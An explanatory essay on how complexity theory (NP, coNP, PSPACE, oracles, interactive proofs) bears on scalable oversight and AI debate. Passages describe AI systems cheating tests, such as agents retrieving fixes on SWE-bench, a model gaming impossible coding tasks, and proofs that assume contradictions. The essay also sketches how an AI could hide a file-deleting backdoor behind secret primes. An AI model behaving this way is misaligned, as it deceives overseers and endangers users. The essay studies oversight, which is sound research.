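# Complexity classes and oracle access in the analysis of AI oversight

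## Complexity classes, proof systems and oracles

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI work that is too long or too complex for the supervisor to check directly. For example, a language model might draft a contract of several hundred pages, in which one bad passage can be expensive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites companies and governments that lost millions of dollars over misplaced commas. Training a model takes many judgments of whether a draft is good, and nobody can pay a lawyer to read every line each time. How much can a person establish about the draft while reading only a small part of it, when most of the available help comes from an AI that the person has no reason to trust?

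Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time, memory and other resources needed to solve them or to check a solution. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied what a weak but honest checker can learn from a powerful party who may be lying. AI safety researchers have borrowed their definitions and theorems since 2018.

### Polynomial time, P, NP and coNP

In complexity theory, a "problem" is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances. "Do any clauses of this contract conflict?" is a problem, and each contract is an instance of it. Theorists write n for the size of an instance and study how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with n in the worst case.

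Suppose a contract has n clauses and testing one group of clauses for a conflict takes one step. If conflicts arise only between two clauses, a program has n(n−1)/2 pairs to test, which is 4,950 for a contract of 100 clauses. If a conflict can arise from any combination of clauses (for example, clause 4 is harmless until clauses 17 and 62 both apply), the program has 2ⁿ combinations to test, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 clauses. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. Testing every pair takes polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of n bounds the number of steps, while testing every combination takes exponential time.

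Complexity theorists call a procedure efficient if it runs in polynomial time. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that a procedure with n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is far worse in practice than one with 1.00000001ⁿ, but replies that the polynomial cutoff has mostly fallen in the right place for the problems people actually meet. The objection is stronger for oversight. If a judge needs n² human opinions to review a contract of n sentences, the number of opinions is polynomial, but a contract of 10,000 sentences would require 100 million of them.

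**P** is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve. One example is deciding whether two whole numbers have a common divisor greater than 1. Euclid's method of repeated division does this with at most about five divisions per digit.

**NP** is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a witness, which is a piece of evidence of polynomial length that lets a polynomial-time verifier confirm the answer. An example is deciding whether there is a round trip of at most 5,000 kilometres through a given set of cities. Finding such a trip may be very hard, but the verifier can check a proposed one by adding up the distances. If the true answer is "no", no evidence will pass the check. In the same way, a reader who is given clauses 4, 17 and 62 doesn't have to search through 10³⁰ combinations.

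**coNP** is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" answer has short, checkable evidence. An example is the problem of deciding whether a propositional formula is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. A single assignment that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no". A "yes" is a claim about all 2ⁿ assignments to the formula's n variables, and nobody knows a general way to support it with short evidence. This is the kind of claim an overseer most wants to check, as in "This contract contains no conflict".

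### Alternation, memory and complete problems

An NP question starts with "there is" and a coNP question with "for all". The **polynomial hierarchy** (PH) consists of the questions formed by alternating a fixed number of these phrases. Theorists write Σₖ for the k-th level if the question opens with "there is" and Πₖ if it opens with "for all". *Complexity Theory* (Obiedkov, 2025) gives a second-level example, which asks whether a formula is the shortest one with its meaning. This is true if for all shorter formulas there is an assignment on which the shorter formula and the original disagree. Simple witnesses no longer seem to be enough, because somebody who wants to prove a "no" can produce a shorter formula but must then convince the verifier that it agrees with the original on every assignment, which is itself a coNP claim.

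**PSPACE** is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It is also what one gets when the number of alternations may grow with the size of the question, and the standard example makes the connection plain. A quantified Boolean formula is a logical formula with a "for all" (∀) or a "there is" (∃) in front for each variable. The problem **TQBF** (true quantified Boolean formulas) asks whether such a formula is true. Take the statement "exactly one of x and y is true". East Carolina University's *PSPACE-Complete Problems* puts the quantifiers before it in both orders:

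- ∀x ∃y (exactly one of x and y is true). This is true, since y can always be the opposite of x.
- ∃y ∀x (exactly one of x and y is true). This is false, since no single y works against both values of x.

A program can evaluate any such formula by trying both values of the first variable, then both values of the second for each of those, and so on. This may take 2ⁿ trials, but the program needs little memory because it only has to keep track of the branch it is on.

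The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* also describes the formula as a game. One player picks the values of the "there is" variables and tries to make the formula true; the opponent picks the values of the "for all" variables and tries to make it false. The formula is true exactly when the first player has a winning strategy. Go on an n × n board, with a limit of n² moves, has the same structure.

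Stockmeyer and Meyer proved in 1973 that TQBF is **complete** for PSPACE. This means that TQBF belongs to PSPACE and that, for every other problem in PSPACE, a polynomial-time translation turns each instance into a quantified formula with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for TQBF would therefore put all of PSPACE inside P. Similarly, any method that lets a weak verifier check claims about TQBF also works for every other PSPACE problem, because the verifier can do the translation itself.

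### The larger classes, and what theorists have proved about the order

**EXP** is the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time. One example is deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board, with no cap on the number of moves. **NEXP** is to EXP what NP is to P. A "yes" answer has a witness, but the witness may be exponentially long, and the verifier gets exponential time to read it. One problem in NEXP is deciding whether any assignment satisfies an exponentially long formula that is described by a small circuit. The witness is a satisfying assignment, which may be exponentially longer than the circuit.

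The last two classes have no resource limits. **R** contains every problem that some program always answers correctly in finite time. One example is whether a given mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols in some fixed formal system. A program can try every string up to that length, although Aaronson notes that for n = 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before it finished. **RE** contains every problem for which some program can confirm each "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". Whether a statement has a proof of any length is in RE, because a search will find a proof if one exists and otherwise never stop. Turing's halting problem, whether a given program ever stops, is also in RE.

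The classes nest as follows (⊆ means "is contained in", ⊊ means "is contained in and smaller than"):

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PH ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊊ R ⊊ RE

coNP also lies between P and PH. Some of the links are easy to see. A program can solve an NP problem in little memory by trying the possible witnesses one after another and erasing each before the next. And a program with polynomial memory has only exponentially many states it can be in, so it must finish within exponential time or go round in a loop for ever.

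It is much harder to settle which of these classes differ. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that sufficiently more time lets programs solve strictly more problems, which implies that P and EXP differ. A later theorem of the same kind separates NP from NEXP, and Turing's work separates R from RE. But nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. Since P and EXP differ, at least one of the inclusions between them must be strict, but nobody knows which. Most theorists expect all the main inclusions to be strict. The claim that a protocol lets a polynomial-time judge handle problems far beyond P because it reaches PSPACE therefore depends on a widely held but unproven conjecture.

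The AI-generated mathematics of late 2026 has not resolved P versus NP. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (December 2026) examines OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims about faster algorithms for a central NP problem and about an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and concludes that neither settles the original question.

### Interactive proofs

A witness is a one-way message that the **prover** sends and the **verifier** checks. The prover is powerful and untrusted, while the verifier is honest and limited to polynomial time. In an **interactive proof**, the verifier may also ask the prover questions, and may choose them at random.

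Random questions can let a verifier check a claim that no document would settle. Say a prover claims that two wines differ, and the verifier cannot taste any difference. The verifier can pour one at random, out of the prover's sight, and ask which it is. If the wines differ, the prover gets it right every time. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is below one in a million.

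Two conditions make a protocol a proof system:

- **Completeness**: if the claim is true, a prover who follows the protocol convinces the verifier with high probability.
- **Soundness**: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover does.

"High probability" usually means at least two thirds. The exact figure hardly matters, since the verifier can repeat the protocol and take the majority result. More importantly, completeness concerns only one cooperative prover, whereas soundness covers every possible cheating strategy. Soundness therefore accounts for most of the protocol's appeal for AI safety, because it requires no assumption about the AI's goals.

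IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with one prover. Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, completing a line of work by several others. A polynomial-time verifier can therefore check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a single prover, who may be lying. PSPACE contains coNP, so this includes the "for all" claims with no known short witness. But the theorem places no limit on the prover's computing power, and it assumes that the problem has an exact mathematical definition.

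### Oracles

That last assumption doesn't hold for contracts. No one can write code that decides whether a clause is unreasonable, so we have to ask a person. The standard way to model this in complexity theory is with an **oracle** O, a black box that takes a question as a string of bits and returns one bit, yes or no. An **oracle machine** is an ordinary program that can also write down a question and receive the oracle's answer in a single step. M^O denotes the program M running with the oracle O.

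Suppose a medical review cites 100 studies, and the question is whether at least 80 of them are methodologically sound. A program can ask a human expert, who serves as the oracle O, "Is this one methodologically flawed?" about each study, count the noes, and output "yes" if there are at least 80. For n studies, this takes n oracle queries and a little addition, so the problem is in **P^O**, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with access to O.

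**NP^O** is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short witness that a polynomial-time program can check with access to O. For example, O might be an expert who judges whether a study is sound, and the problem might be whether a list of 100 studies contains ten sound ones that together cover all twelve patient groups in a guideline. The witness is a list of ten such studies. The verifier asks the expert about each one and checks that all twelve groups are covered. Without the witness, a program could ask about all 100 studies and might then still face about 17 trillion ways of choosing ten. Clever programs will often do better than trying them all, but no known method always runs in polynomial time as the lists grow. The witness reduces the number of expert opinions from 100 to ten and also reduces the computation.

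The expert may need a whole day for each study, but the oracle model counts each query as one step. Work on oversight therefore measures human effort by the number of oracle queries, counted separately from running time.

Other classes can take an oracle superscript too, but adding one can make a theorem false. IP = PSPACE, for example, fails for some oracles. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) reaches PSPACE with two competing provers, using an argument that holds for every oracle.

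### The dictionary between oversight and complexity theory

| Complexity theory | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Verifier | The judge, who follows fixed rules and accepts or rejects a claim |
| Prover | The AI that argues for the claim |
| Oracle O | Human opinion |
| Oracle query | One question put to a person |
| Oracle machine M | A plan or set of instructions in ordinary language |
| Witness | A proposed solution, with the argument for it |

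The human overseer appears twice in this table. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the verifier as a human and also lets the oracle stand for human judgement. The verifier's role is mechanical. It chooses a passage, sends it to an expert and compares the reply with what the AI claimed, while the oracle supplies all the judgement. The oracle can also stand for a web search, a database or a camera.

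Provers can also query the oracle, which sounds odd if the oracle is a panel of lawyers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras interpret a prover's query as the AI using what it learned in training to predict a person's answer, and a verifier's query as a question put to a real person. Only the verifier's queries take human time. This interpretation assumes that the AI predicts people well.

Researchers differ on whether to model the human as an oracle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's original model had no oracle. They replaced the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H that labels statements true or false, and they warned that the resulting arguments "are analogies only". A proof can use the structure of an algorithm's code, but it can use only the answers of an oracle, which is closer to the position of someone dealing with a human expert. Unlike people, however, the basic version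 of the oracle gives the same answer to the same question every time and answers hard questions as readily as easy ones. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras relax the first of these idealisations by letting each answer be a random draw, so that two raters, or one rater on two days, can disagree about the same clause.

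## Is checking an answer easier than finding one?

People who think a weak judge can oversee a stronger AI often argue that checking work is easier than producing it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave this as the motivation from complexity theory for their work on debate, and others cite the conjecture that P ≠ NP in support. But that conjecture concerns problems whose "yes" answers come with checkable evidence, and many of an overseer's questions have answers without such evidence.

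### Leike's argument and Wentworth's

Jan Leike, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that in most domains, evaluating work is easier than doing it. His plan was for AI systems to do most alignment research (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) while humans evaluate the results, which saves labour only if evaluating the research is easier than doing it. He cites the common belief that P ≠ NP, but most of his examples are informal. Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well, people who could never build a phone can compare two of them, and employers assess their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes.

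Leike's most quantitative evidence comes from an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. By his estimate, a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours in total to review. The committees still agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for the top-rated papers. But two committees would agree on 62.5% of the papers even if each accepted a random quarter of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right, since both committees can overlook the same mistake. Leike claims only that evaluation is easier for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

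John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, draws the opposite lesson from consumer goods. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he claims that most objects in his house are bad in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. For example, a badly placed screen makes his neck sore, and it takes him some effort to work out why. Companies have little incentive to fix faults that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects alignment research delegated to AI to have similar unnoticed faults, because humans won't know what to pay attention to. He attributes the opposing view, that verification is generally easy, to Paul Christiano, who helped to propose debate. Some commenters on the essay deny that Christiano holds this view.

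One reply in that discussion is that hidden faults in a fridge are no evidence against the claim that checking is *easier* than making, because a buyer who can't spot the faults would probably build a much worse fridge. This is correct, but whether it helps depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If the AI's work only has to be better than what people would produce without it, it's enough for checking to be easier than making. If one missed fault could be fatal, the check also has to be reliable. Wentworth argues that if human survival depends on even one property of an AI system that people can't verify, such as the absence of strategic deception, they can't safely outsource the alignment of that system.

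### Which claims have short evidence

Problems in NP have answers that are easy to check by definition. If P ≠ NP, finding those answers is sometimes hard, but that wouldn't show that any real task is in NP. A commenter on Wentworth's essay says that choosing the fridge that best serves one's long-term values is outside NP. Another replies that this isn't a computational problem at all, since nobody can describe a procedure that would solve it even with unlimited computing power. The reply seems right, and if so, complexity theory can't support either side on such questions until somebody defines what a correct answer is.

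Claims about code are closer to the formal setting. Suppose an AI has written a function that takes two 64-bit numbers, and a wrong result is precisely defined. A witness for "this code has a flaw" is a pair of numbers for which the function gives a wrong result, and the reviewer can check it by running the function on that pair. "This code has no flaw" is a coNP-type claim about all 2¹²⁸ pairs, which are far too many to test. If all true claims of this type had short witnesses, NP would equal coNP. Most theorists expect that the two classes differ, which would also imply P ≠ NP. So anyone whose optimism about checking rests on the standard conjectures should also accept that some flawless programs have no short proof of being flawless.

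Better bug-finding only partly helps. Leike was encouraged by an experiment in which a model that wrote critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unassisted. People can confirm each flaw, but they can't tell from the number found how many are left. Aaronson describes the same asymmetry for neural networks in *Theory and AI Alignment*. A single disastrous input is a witness that a network is dangerous, but he doubts that there is generally a short witness that no such input exists.

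Many programs do have short proofs of correctness, especially if the programmer writes the code with a proof in mind. In formal verification, a program checks a proof that some code meets a written specification. The difficulty then moves to writing the right specification. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of verified code for classical algorithms, found that models sometimes passed the checker by assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows. In other cases they replaced the requested algorithm with a simpler one and proved that correct, so the proof could be valid even though the user didn't get what they asked for.

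The claim "This is the best plan" can be harder still to check. If a formula gives every plan a score, the claim means that no other plan scores higher, which is again a single "for all". But most plans have to cope with events the planner doesn't control. Suppose a hospital's evacuation plan takes at most three hours no matter which of the 60 nearby roads are blocked. No other plan has a better guarantee if, for every other plan, some set of blocked roads makes it take at least three hours. Whether this is true is a question at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A critic can name a rival plan, but must then show that it takes less than three hours for each of about 10¹⁸ sets of blocked roads. If the planner and the events take turns over many rounds, the question becomes a game like those in PSPACE.

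### The worst case and the typical case

Even for a problem in NP, P ≠ NP doesn't tell us how hard a given task is. It means that for some NP problems, any polynomial-time program gets some instances wrong, but those instances might be rare, or larger than anyone will ever need to solve. For example, deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of values to its variables is one of the hardest problems in NP, yet engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to do this for formulas with many thousands of variables.

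The conjecture is also about how the number of steps grows as the input gets longer. The number of possible contracts of at most 100 pages is finite, so a table listing the right answer for each would count as a fast solution for contracts of that length, although nobody could ever build it. Even if P equals NP, the polynomial-time algorithms for finding answers might all take too many steps to be useful, and finding answers would then remain much harder than checking them in practice.

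So everyday experience with reviewing is better evidence about ordinary tasks than P ≠ NP is. But this experience comes from reviewing work by humans who mostly weren't trying to fool the reviewer. Leike concedes that inputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. In his example, a programmer can plant a backdoor (a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour) in a model by controlling only the random numbers in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know about this trick will miss it.

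The problem can arise even if the AI isn't deceptive. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human approval concentrates an AI's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If that's right, a reviewer who catches 95% of the mistakes in human work might catch far fewer in the work of a model trained to satisfy that reviewer. They don't measure the size of this effect, but they do cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, when given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default.

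### What the maker knows and the checker can't find

The standard example of easy checking is factoring a large number. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them from the product. As far as anyone knows, recovering them is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second.

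The same example also shows how an AI could know something about its own work that no reviewer can discover. Suppose an AI secretly picks two such primes whose product N ends in 1, and writes N into a program with this rule: if the user enters a number that divides N, lies strictly between 1 and N, and ends in 7, delete all files. Either the primes end in 3 and 7, in which case exactly one input deletes the files, or they both end in 1 or both end in 9, in which case the rule is harmless. The AI knows which. A reviewer can read every line of the code and still has no known fast way to tell, and random tests will practically never hit the one bad input. The two primes would settle the question either way, so a short witness exists whether or not the code is dangerous. But only the AI has it, and a malicious AI would keep it secret. (An AI can also build a false argument on arithmetic like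 this, so that nobody can find the wrong step.)

Leike lists related exceptions. For example, encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether given data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. When he made a similar point in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member objected that digital signatures work the other way round, since they are very hard to forge and anyone can verify them. Cryptographers can make either producing or checking the data hard by choosing who gets the key.

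A sensible reviewer would refuse to approve a program with an unexplained 2,000-digit number in it, and this is the best response to many of the supposed counterexamples. In the halting problem, for instance, anyone can write a program that stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. The reviewer doesn't need such a method, because she can accept only programs that obviously stop or come with a proof she can check. The burden of proof is then on the AI, as it is on the prover in the definition of NP. In proof-system terms, the reviewer keeps soundness but gives up some completeness, because she'll also reject good work for which the AI has no short evidence. This works only if she notices that something is unexplained, and the backdoor in Leike's example is dangerous because the training code looks ordinary.

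### Measured gaps differ from task to task

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, claims that checking an answer is now harder than finding one for coding agents, because models produce complex code easily and people struggle to check it reliably. The team trained agents to repair real software and rewarded them when the repaired code passed automated tests. Some agents passed without doing the intended work, for example by retrieving the original fix from the internet. The team then filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests and monitored how the agents reached their solutions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of such repairs, the share of tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share they solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

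Running the tests took little computation. The difficulty was that code could pass them without doing what the user wanted, so these results don't show that checking code takes more computation than writing it. The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem is as weak a basis for pessimism as P ≠ NP is for optimism, because it concerns a method that must work for all programs, while a reviewer has one program to check and can ask its author to simplify it.

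When language models check their own or other models' answers, the gap also depends on the subject. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews earlier work in which dedicated verifiers improved results in mathematics and coding. However, one group of researchers found no gap for the model Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. West and colleagues found cases where models seemed better at generating answers than at verifying them.

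Whether checking is easier can also depend on which claim about a piece of work is being checked. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, while anyone can quickly verify that it works. A visitor can see that the photos load, but not whether some sequence of requests would expose everyone's private messages.

Alignment research is just as mixed. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. He is more worried about conceptual work that resembles philosophy, which he thinks humans have a worse record of evaluating. Leike's more recent *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is consistent with this. He reports measurable progress in several areas but not much on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria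 for success, even though his team's scalable oversight work focused on them for a good part of 2025. He is still optimistic, partly because he expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher.

An overseer who wants to use this gap therefore has to show that it exists for the particular claim. If the claim has no short witness, the overseer may still learn something by asking questions. For example, if one AI claims that a program has no flaw, a second AI can earn a reward for finding one, and the judge then only has to check the flaw it points to. In debate, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, the two AIs understand the full tree of relevant information and the human verifies just one path down it. If the second AI finds nothing, that is evidence for the program only to the extent that the AI would have found a flaw if there were one, and in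 the secret primes example it probably wouldn't have.

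## Debate between two AIs and the class PSPACE

A critic's objection can be as hard to judge as the work it criticises. If one AI approves a contract and a second objects that clause 17 is unenforceable, a client with no legal training may not know which to believe. The AIs could then take turns rebutting each other until they disagree about something the client can check. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems to do this as a competitive game called debate. They concluded that, if the debaters played perfectly, the problems a weak judge could settle this way are those in PSPACE. Later theoretical work on AI oversight builds on this result.

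Theorists had worked out the computational power of such contests by 1976. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) wrote about "debate systems" in which two powerful players argue before a weak verifier. The new idea in 2018 was to train AIs to play the game, with a person as the verifier.

### The game

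Two AIs, Alice and Bob, see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so anything that improves Alice's chance of winning reduces Bob's by the same amount. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which one model plays against copies of itself and learns from the wins and losses, as DeepMind did with its Go and chess program AlphaZero. After training, users can ask for an answer without staging a debate.

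Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. One path through the tree of possible arguments can be enough, because each debater attacks the other's weakest point. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has in effect conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

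The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Whether this is true with human judges is an empirical question, but if the judge is an algorithm, one can prove which questions perfect debaters would answer correctly.

### From P to PSPACE, one statement at a time

In the proof, the polynomial-time algorithm H takes the human's place. It reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs "yes" or "no". Alice argues for "yes", Bob argues for "no", and H's output decides who wins.

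Suppose a town wants to be able to evacuate within three hours, and H can calculate how long any plan takes with any set of roads closed. H can check without help whether a particular plan is fast enough when every road is open. Questions like this make up P. If the question is whether a fast enough plan exists, Alice can propose one and H only has to calculate how long it takes. Questions that can be settled this way make up NP.

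If the plan has to work whichever sixth of the roads floods, Alice proposes a plan, Bob chooses which roads to flood, and H calculates how long the evacuation takes. In a town with 60 roads, Bob can choose from about 75 billion sets of ten. H still does only one calculation, because if any set defeats the plan, a Bob who plays perfectly will find one. The question has the form "there is a plan such that for all floods, the evacuation takes at most three hours", so with one rebuttal, H can decide questions in Σ₂, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

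If drivers can take detours once they know which roads have flooded, Alice gets another turn to name the detours, and the question moves up to the third level. In general, n alternating statements give the n-th level. Finally, the roads might flood one after another, with Alice redirecting the traffic each time. The number of turns then grows with the size of the town, and debates whose length can grow polynomially give PSPACE. Irving and colleagues also match each step with a way of training AI:

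| Statements | What H is used to decide | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning, where the model imitates human answers |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning, where a human scores the model's answer |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂ | Two-round game |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | Σₙ | n-round game |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Game of variable length |

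In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker credits Stockmeyer and Wrathall with essentially showing in 1976 that debates with k statements settle exactly the problems in the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy, if either side may open. Nobody has proved that the levels differ. If two neighbouring levels were equal, all the higher ones would equal them too, and adding another statement to a debate of that length would gain nothing. Most theorists doubt that this happens.

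### Why debate reaches PSPACE and goes no further

Irving and colleagues proved that debates of polynomial length can settle every problem in PSPACE. Such debates can't settle any problem outside PSPACE, and Drucker traces the full equivalence to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976. Both halves of the proof use TQBF. Alice sets the "there is" variables to try to make the formula true, and Bob sets the "for all" variables to try to make it false.

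Consider this true formula:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (not y or z)

Alice can always win by making x true, which satisfies the first bracket whatever happens later. If Bob then makes y false, that satisfies the second bracket. If he makes y true, Alice satisfies the second bracket by making z true.

Now consider a false one:

∃x ∀y: x = y

Alice has to commit to a value of x first, and Bob then gives y the opposite value. Whatever she does, he wins.

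In both cases the judge only has to put the chosen values into the formula and evaluate it, which takes polynomial time. TQBF is complete for PSPACE, so the judge can translate any other PSPACE question into such a formula, and debate therefore settles every problem in the class.

The translation uses repeated halving, which Irving and colleagues illustrate by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must say how many are in each half of the range. If she correctly puts 41,538 of them below 500,000, she must claim 36,962 above it, which is two too many. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits that count too, and each time at least one of the two new counts must be wrong. After 20 splits they are down to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice had given the true total, she could have split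 it truthfully every time, and Bob could not have found a false count.

*Lecture Notes 7* (Bun, 2023) describes the same game for any program with limited memory. If a complete snapshot of the program at any moment fits into 100 bits, there are only 2¹⁰⁰ possible snapshots, so a program that ever reaches the answer "yes" does so within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Alice claims that the program reaches "yes" and names the snapshot halfway through the run. Bob chooses one of the halves, Alice names the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 100 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check against the program's instructions. If the program never reaches "yes", at least one of the halves contains a false claim for Bob to pursue, whichever midpoint Alice names.

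To turn this game into a formula, write Rᵢ(A, B) for "the program gets from snapshot A to snapshot B in at most 2ⁱ steps". The obvious definition is that there is a midpoint M for which both halves hold:

Rᵢ(A, B) = ∃M: Rᵢ₋₁(A, M) and Rᵢ₋₁(M, B)

But this mentions Rᵢ₋₁ twice, so the formula doubles in length at each level and ends up exponentially long. The proof in Rao (2018), in *Lecture 12*, avoids this by using "for all" to cover both halves with one copy:

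Rᵢ(A, B) = ∃M ∀(X, Y) in {(A, M), (M, B)}: Rᵢ₋₁(X, Y)

The "for all" represents Bob's choice of which half to challenge. Each level now adds only a fixed amount of text, so the judge can write down the whole formula in polynomial time. R₀, the claim about a single step, is a short formula that describes how the program works.

Conversely, any debate with polynomially many statements of polynomial length and a polynomial-time judge can be written as a quantified formula that is true exactly when Alice wins under optimal play. Each bit that Alice writes becomes a "there is" variable, and each bit that Bob writes becomes a "for all" variable. The judge's calculation becomes a formula of polynomial size, with extra "there is" variables for its intermediate steps.

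A program can evaluate a debate written as a quantified formula branch by branch. In the true formula above, it finds that x = false fails, because Bob can reply with y = false, and that x = true succeeds against both of Bob's replies. Rao shows that the memory required is at most proportional to the number of variables times the length of the formula. A debate of 100 statements with 100 bits each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts, but the program needs to hold only one at a time. Deciding the outcome of any such debate is therefore a PSPACE problem. Chess on an n × n board with no limit on the number of moves is complete for EXP, so these debates could settle it only if PSPACE and EXP were equal.

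A single prover facing random questions also reaches PSPACE, by Shamir's theorem. Drucker describes this kind of interactive proof as a debate in which one player moves completely at random. A second AI therefore doesn't let the judge settle any more problems in this setting, although the proof for debate, unlike Shamir's, still works when everyone can consult an oracle.

### What the theorem takes for granted

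The result assumes optimal play. If Alice opens the true formula above with x = false, Bob replies with y = false and wins even though the formula is true. If Bob copies Alice's value in the false formula, she wins. The judge sees only the final values and cannot tell that a player made a mistake. This guarantee is weaker than soundness in an interactive proof with one prover, which protects the verifier whatever the prover does, because a debate judge is protected from a lying Alice only if Bob plays well enough to beat her.

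Only the debater arguing for the correct answer needs to play optimally, because a winning strategy works against every opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to explain why self-play might produce honest debaters. They treat the probability that the judge accepts as Alice's payoff and the probability that the judge rejects as Bob's. With these payoffs, whoever argues for the correct answer has a strategy that secures the larger expected payoff. This does not show that training would find that strategy.

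The debaters also have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Alice has to know the exact count for each range, and Bob has to know which of her counts is wrong. For numbers of n bits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, or about 10³⁰ steps when n is 200. The judge's part is easy at that size, but no real AI could play either side. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time.)

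Finally, the judge has to apply a fixed rule without mistakes, and whoever sets up the debate can choose that rule to suit the problem. The theorem depends heavily on this. It guarantees that for each PSPACE problem there is some judge under whom perfect debaters reach the right answer, but not that a particular person, with her own way of weighing arguments, is such a judge. For the holiday question, nobody has written down a rule H. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) makes the related point that few problems naturally take the form of two-player zero-sum games.

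In theory, the judge can decide a long debate without reading all of it. Irving and colleagues note that their result still holds if the judge can look at only a few statements at a time. Condon and colleagues prove the much stronger result that a judge who reads only a constant number of randomly chosen bits can decide every PSPACE problem with high probability, provided the players write their moves in a suitable error-resistant format.

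It is less clear whether people can judge each step correctly. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and the two debaters argue until they reach an inference so simple that the judge can check its form without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks valid.

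Another worry about debate is that judges will side with whichever debater agrees with them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on claims about science and technology that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, with three turns each. Before reading a debate, 41.3% of the human judges chose the true claim, and afterwards 57.6% did. Hearing a single AI argue for one side did not improve accuracy. When weaker language models were the judges, the results were mixed.

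Irving and colleagues warn that the class results are only analogies, meaning that they don't expect any practical machine-learning method to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem does give them hope that debate might be limited only by the strength of the models and developers' ability to train them, rather than by what a human can check.

### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from only four or six randomly chosen inked pixels. Two players could see the whole image, and one had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one inked pixel each, and the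 judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

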